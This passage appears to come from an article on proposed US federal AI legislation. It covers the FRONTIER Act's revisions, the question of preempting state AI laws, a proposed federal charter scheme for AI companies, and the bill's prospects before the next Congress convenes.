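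The same opinion article, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the bill. The heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, which is not what Stigler would have expected, since he thought large companies wanted rules that hurt their smaller rivals. They may mainly want one national rule in place of many state ones. The tech trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Complying with many different laws is a fixed cost, so a single rule would help small developers too.

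The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. On November 19 Trahan outlined revisions that would let stricter state laws stand and let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, which would be closer to drug approval.

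Representative Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, has made the proposal closest to the old bank charters. Under her National AI Charter Act framework, AI companies would need federal charters, renewed every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would also need the approval of Congress. Congress could reject a company that met every safety standard, so it could use the vote to limit the number of large AI companies. Chartered companies could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both, much as banks were separated from securities firms in the 1930s. This rule might help newcomers, because data center owners would no longer compete with the developers that rent from them. It would also force some of the leading companies to break up.

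Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but at the end of November Trahan had not released the full revised text. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could seek stricter rules, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto.
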